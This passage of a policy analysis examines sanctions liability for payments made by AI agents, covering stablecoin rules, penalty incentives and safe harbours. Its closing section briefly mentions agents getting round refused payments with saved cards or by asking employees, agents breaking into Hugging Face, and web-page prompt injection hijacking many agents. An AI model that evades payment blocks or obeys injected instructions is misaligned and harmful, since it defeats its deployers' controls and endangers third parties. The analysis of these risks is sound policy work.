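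| One payment of $12,000, ordinary | $6,000 | $25,000 | 24% |
| 300 payments of $40, egregious | $56.7 million | $113.3 million | 50% |

The discount therefore gives a strong reason to report many small, innocent payments but a much weaker one to report serious violations. The ten-year limitation period makes reporting more attractive. If investigators have a 5 percent chance of finding a payment each year, they have a 40 percent chance of finding it within that period. A manager who hides a known violation and lets the payments continue also risks prosecution.

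Kraken benefited from reporting itself to OFAC, and Exodus missed the chance to do so. Because agents act so quickly, Enzer and colleagues advise deciding in advance who investigates and who contacts OFAC. Even a deployer that reports quickly gets no credit for a payment that its wallet provider blocked and had to report. It may also lose the credit for earlier payments to the same seller if OFAC considers them substantially similar. The deployer therefore has a reason to screen payments itself and not leave it all to the provider.

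### What the GENIUS Act adds

When an agent pays in stablecoins, the issuer's smart contract moves the tokens, so the issuer may be able to stop a payment that everyone else missed. Under the rule that FinCEN and OFAC proposed in April, issuers would have to be able to stop payments even between people who aren't their customers. They would have to freeze tokens that a blocked person tries to use and reject transfers by users who are in Iran but aren't blocked. At a minimum, they would have to screen for addresses on the SDN list.

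The proposal keeps strict liability, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) point out that an issuer may be unable to tell that an unlisted address belongs to a sanctioned party. A separate June proposal would require issuers to identify only their direct customers, because regulators considered it unfeasible to check every holder (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). Issuers could therefore be liable for dealings with people they have no duty to identify and no reliable way to recognise. Unless OFAC uses its discretion, liability for those dealings would mostly make issuing stablecoins more expensive rather than encourage issuers to take care.

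Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act AML/CFT and Sanctions Framework* (2026) reports penalties under the proposal of up to $100,000 a day, plus another $100,000 a day for knowingly lacking an effective sanctions programme. FinCEN and OFAC define "knowingly" to include what a company should have known.

Much of this rulemaking is unfinished. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its main stablecoin rule in October 2026. The rule takes effect with the GENIUS Act on 18 January 2027 but leaves sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The April proposal had not been finalized by early December, and its requirements would begin 12 months after the final version is issued. In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury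 stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*.

Agent payments may also be less common than the publicity suggests. Clifford Chance says that x402 has reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but that volumes had fallen substantially by June, raising doubts about how much of the early use was genuine demand. OpenAI has withdrawn its checkout pilot.

### Incentives to do the wrong thing

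Strict liability can also push companies towards choices that make the public less safe.

One way developers could respond to this liability is to give up control, as Tornado Cash's developers did with its pools. An AI company could sell agent software that customers run themselves and that the company cannot suspend. The company would be safer from OFAC, but a customer's agent would be harder to stop if it went wrong.

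This kind of liability would also encourage companies to know less, because the size of a penalty depends heavily on what the company knew. A company might decide that its support agent should never ask where users are and should delete its logs after a day. OFAC can treat this as recklessness if it finds out why the company did it, but the company can often cite privacy or storage costs, which may be genuine reasons.

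The third is to turn away whole groups of lawful customers, as some platforms did after the Tornado Cash designation. An agent could do this without any employee deciding to. If instructed to avoid sanctions risk, it might skip every seller in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, and those sellers would never learn why. A deployer could detect this by using its logs to compare how often the agent rejects sellers from different countries, but sanctions penalties give it no reason to look.

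Compliance also costs small companies more per payment. Suppose a sanctions officer and screening software cost $200,000 a year. A company that makes 10,000 payments pays $20 for each one, while a company that makes 100 million pays a fifth of a cent. Small deployers can partly avoid this by using a wallet provider's screening, but they then depend on the provider and are exposed to its mistakes. Participants in the roundtable worried that regulators would put the duties on licensed financial firms, because they can reach those firms, and leave the companies that write the software and protocols outside the rules.

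### Safe harbours and duties that follow control

One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all penalties if it meets set conditions. For agents, the condition could be that an independent tester has tried to get forbidden payments through the signing layer and failed. Clifford Chance reports that the market is expected to develop certification for agents, modelled on PCI-DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments.

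The American retailer Target passed its assessment under the card standard in September 2013, but hackers stole data on about 40 million cards from it that November and December. A certificate describes a system only as it was on the day of the test, and agents change whenever someone updates the model or its instructions. Shielding certified companies from all liability would also remove the main advantage of strict liability, since liability would no longer give them a reason to consider risks that the test didn't cover.

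A narrower safe harbour would keep most of the benefit. If OFAC promised not to treat a case as egregious when the company had recently tested its controls and fixed the problems it found, the starting penalty for the 300 payments could not exceed $300,000, even if the company had not disclosed them. The company would still pay for its violations, but it could predict roughly how much. OFAC already considers a company's compliance programme when deciding whether a case is egregious, so the change would mostly replace discretion with a commitment.

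The April proposal contains a partial precedent. Under it, FinCEN would be unlikely to act against an issuer's anti-money-laundering programme without evidence of a "significant or systemic failure". That policy does not cover OFAC's penalties for sanctions violations.

The proposal would also let issuers join an existing scheme that protects financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. This addresses the incentive to know less by rewarding companies for asking questions. Hosts of AI agents are generally not financial institutions, so Congress might have to extend the scheme to them.

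One participant in the roundtable wanted relief for small companies with few transactions. The proposed stablecoin rule would instead require the same five compliance components of every issuer but let each scale them to its size. An exemption would be simpler, but a sanctioned seller could look for exempt companies, or a large operation could split into small ones to qualify.

Another approach gives each duty to whoever can carry it out. The wallet provider would screen addresses, the deployer would set limits and read the logs, and the host would block users who say they are in Iran. This fits how OFAC assigned fault to the exchanges, but it also gives companies a reason to give up control.

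Congress dealt with that problem for stablecoins by making control compulsory. Under the Act, an issuer may not issue tokens it cannot freeze. Lawmakers could similarly require anyone who hosts agents for the public to keep the power to stop them. But this power can also harm innocent people, and stablecoin issuers already freeze many wallets that match no public OFAC listing. The requirement would also in effect ban publishing model weights, because a developer has no way to recall a copy.

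### What payment controls would miss

All these safeguards deal with payments or conversations with users, but some of the greatest risks from AI developers involve neither. A signing layer would not have detected OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and a list of sanctioned parties would not have helped.

The safeguards also depend on the agent giving up when a payment is refused. An agent pursuing a goal might instead use a card number saved in a browser or ask an employee to send the money. Clifford Chance reports participants' concern that AI systems already test the boundaries of their instructions. A deployer can block the payment methods it knows about, but only the developer can change how the model responds to a blocked payment.

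Some faults affect every user of a model at once. Clifford Chance warns that one malicious instruction hidden in a web page could exploit thousands of agents at the same time. If 5,000 shops each lost $40 to a sanctioned group this way, the group would receive $200,000, but OFAC would probably ignore each shop's small payment. The developer is in the best position to fix the fault, but sanctions penalties would give it little reason to, because the shops made the payments.

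Safeguards like payment screening also do not cover decisions a developer makes before it has any customers, such as how to train a model, whether to test the model's hacking skills and whether to publish its weights.
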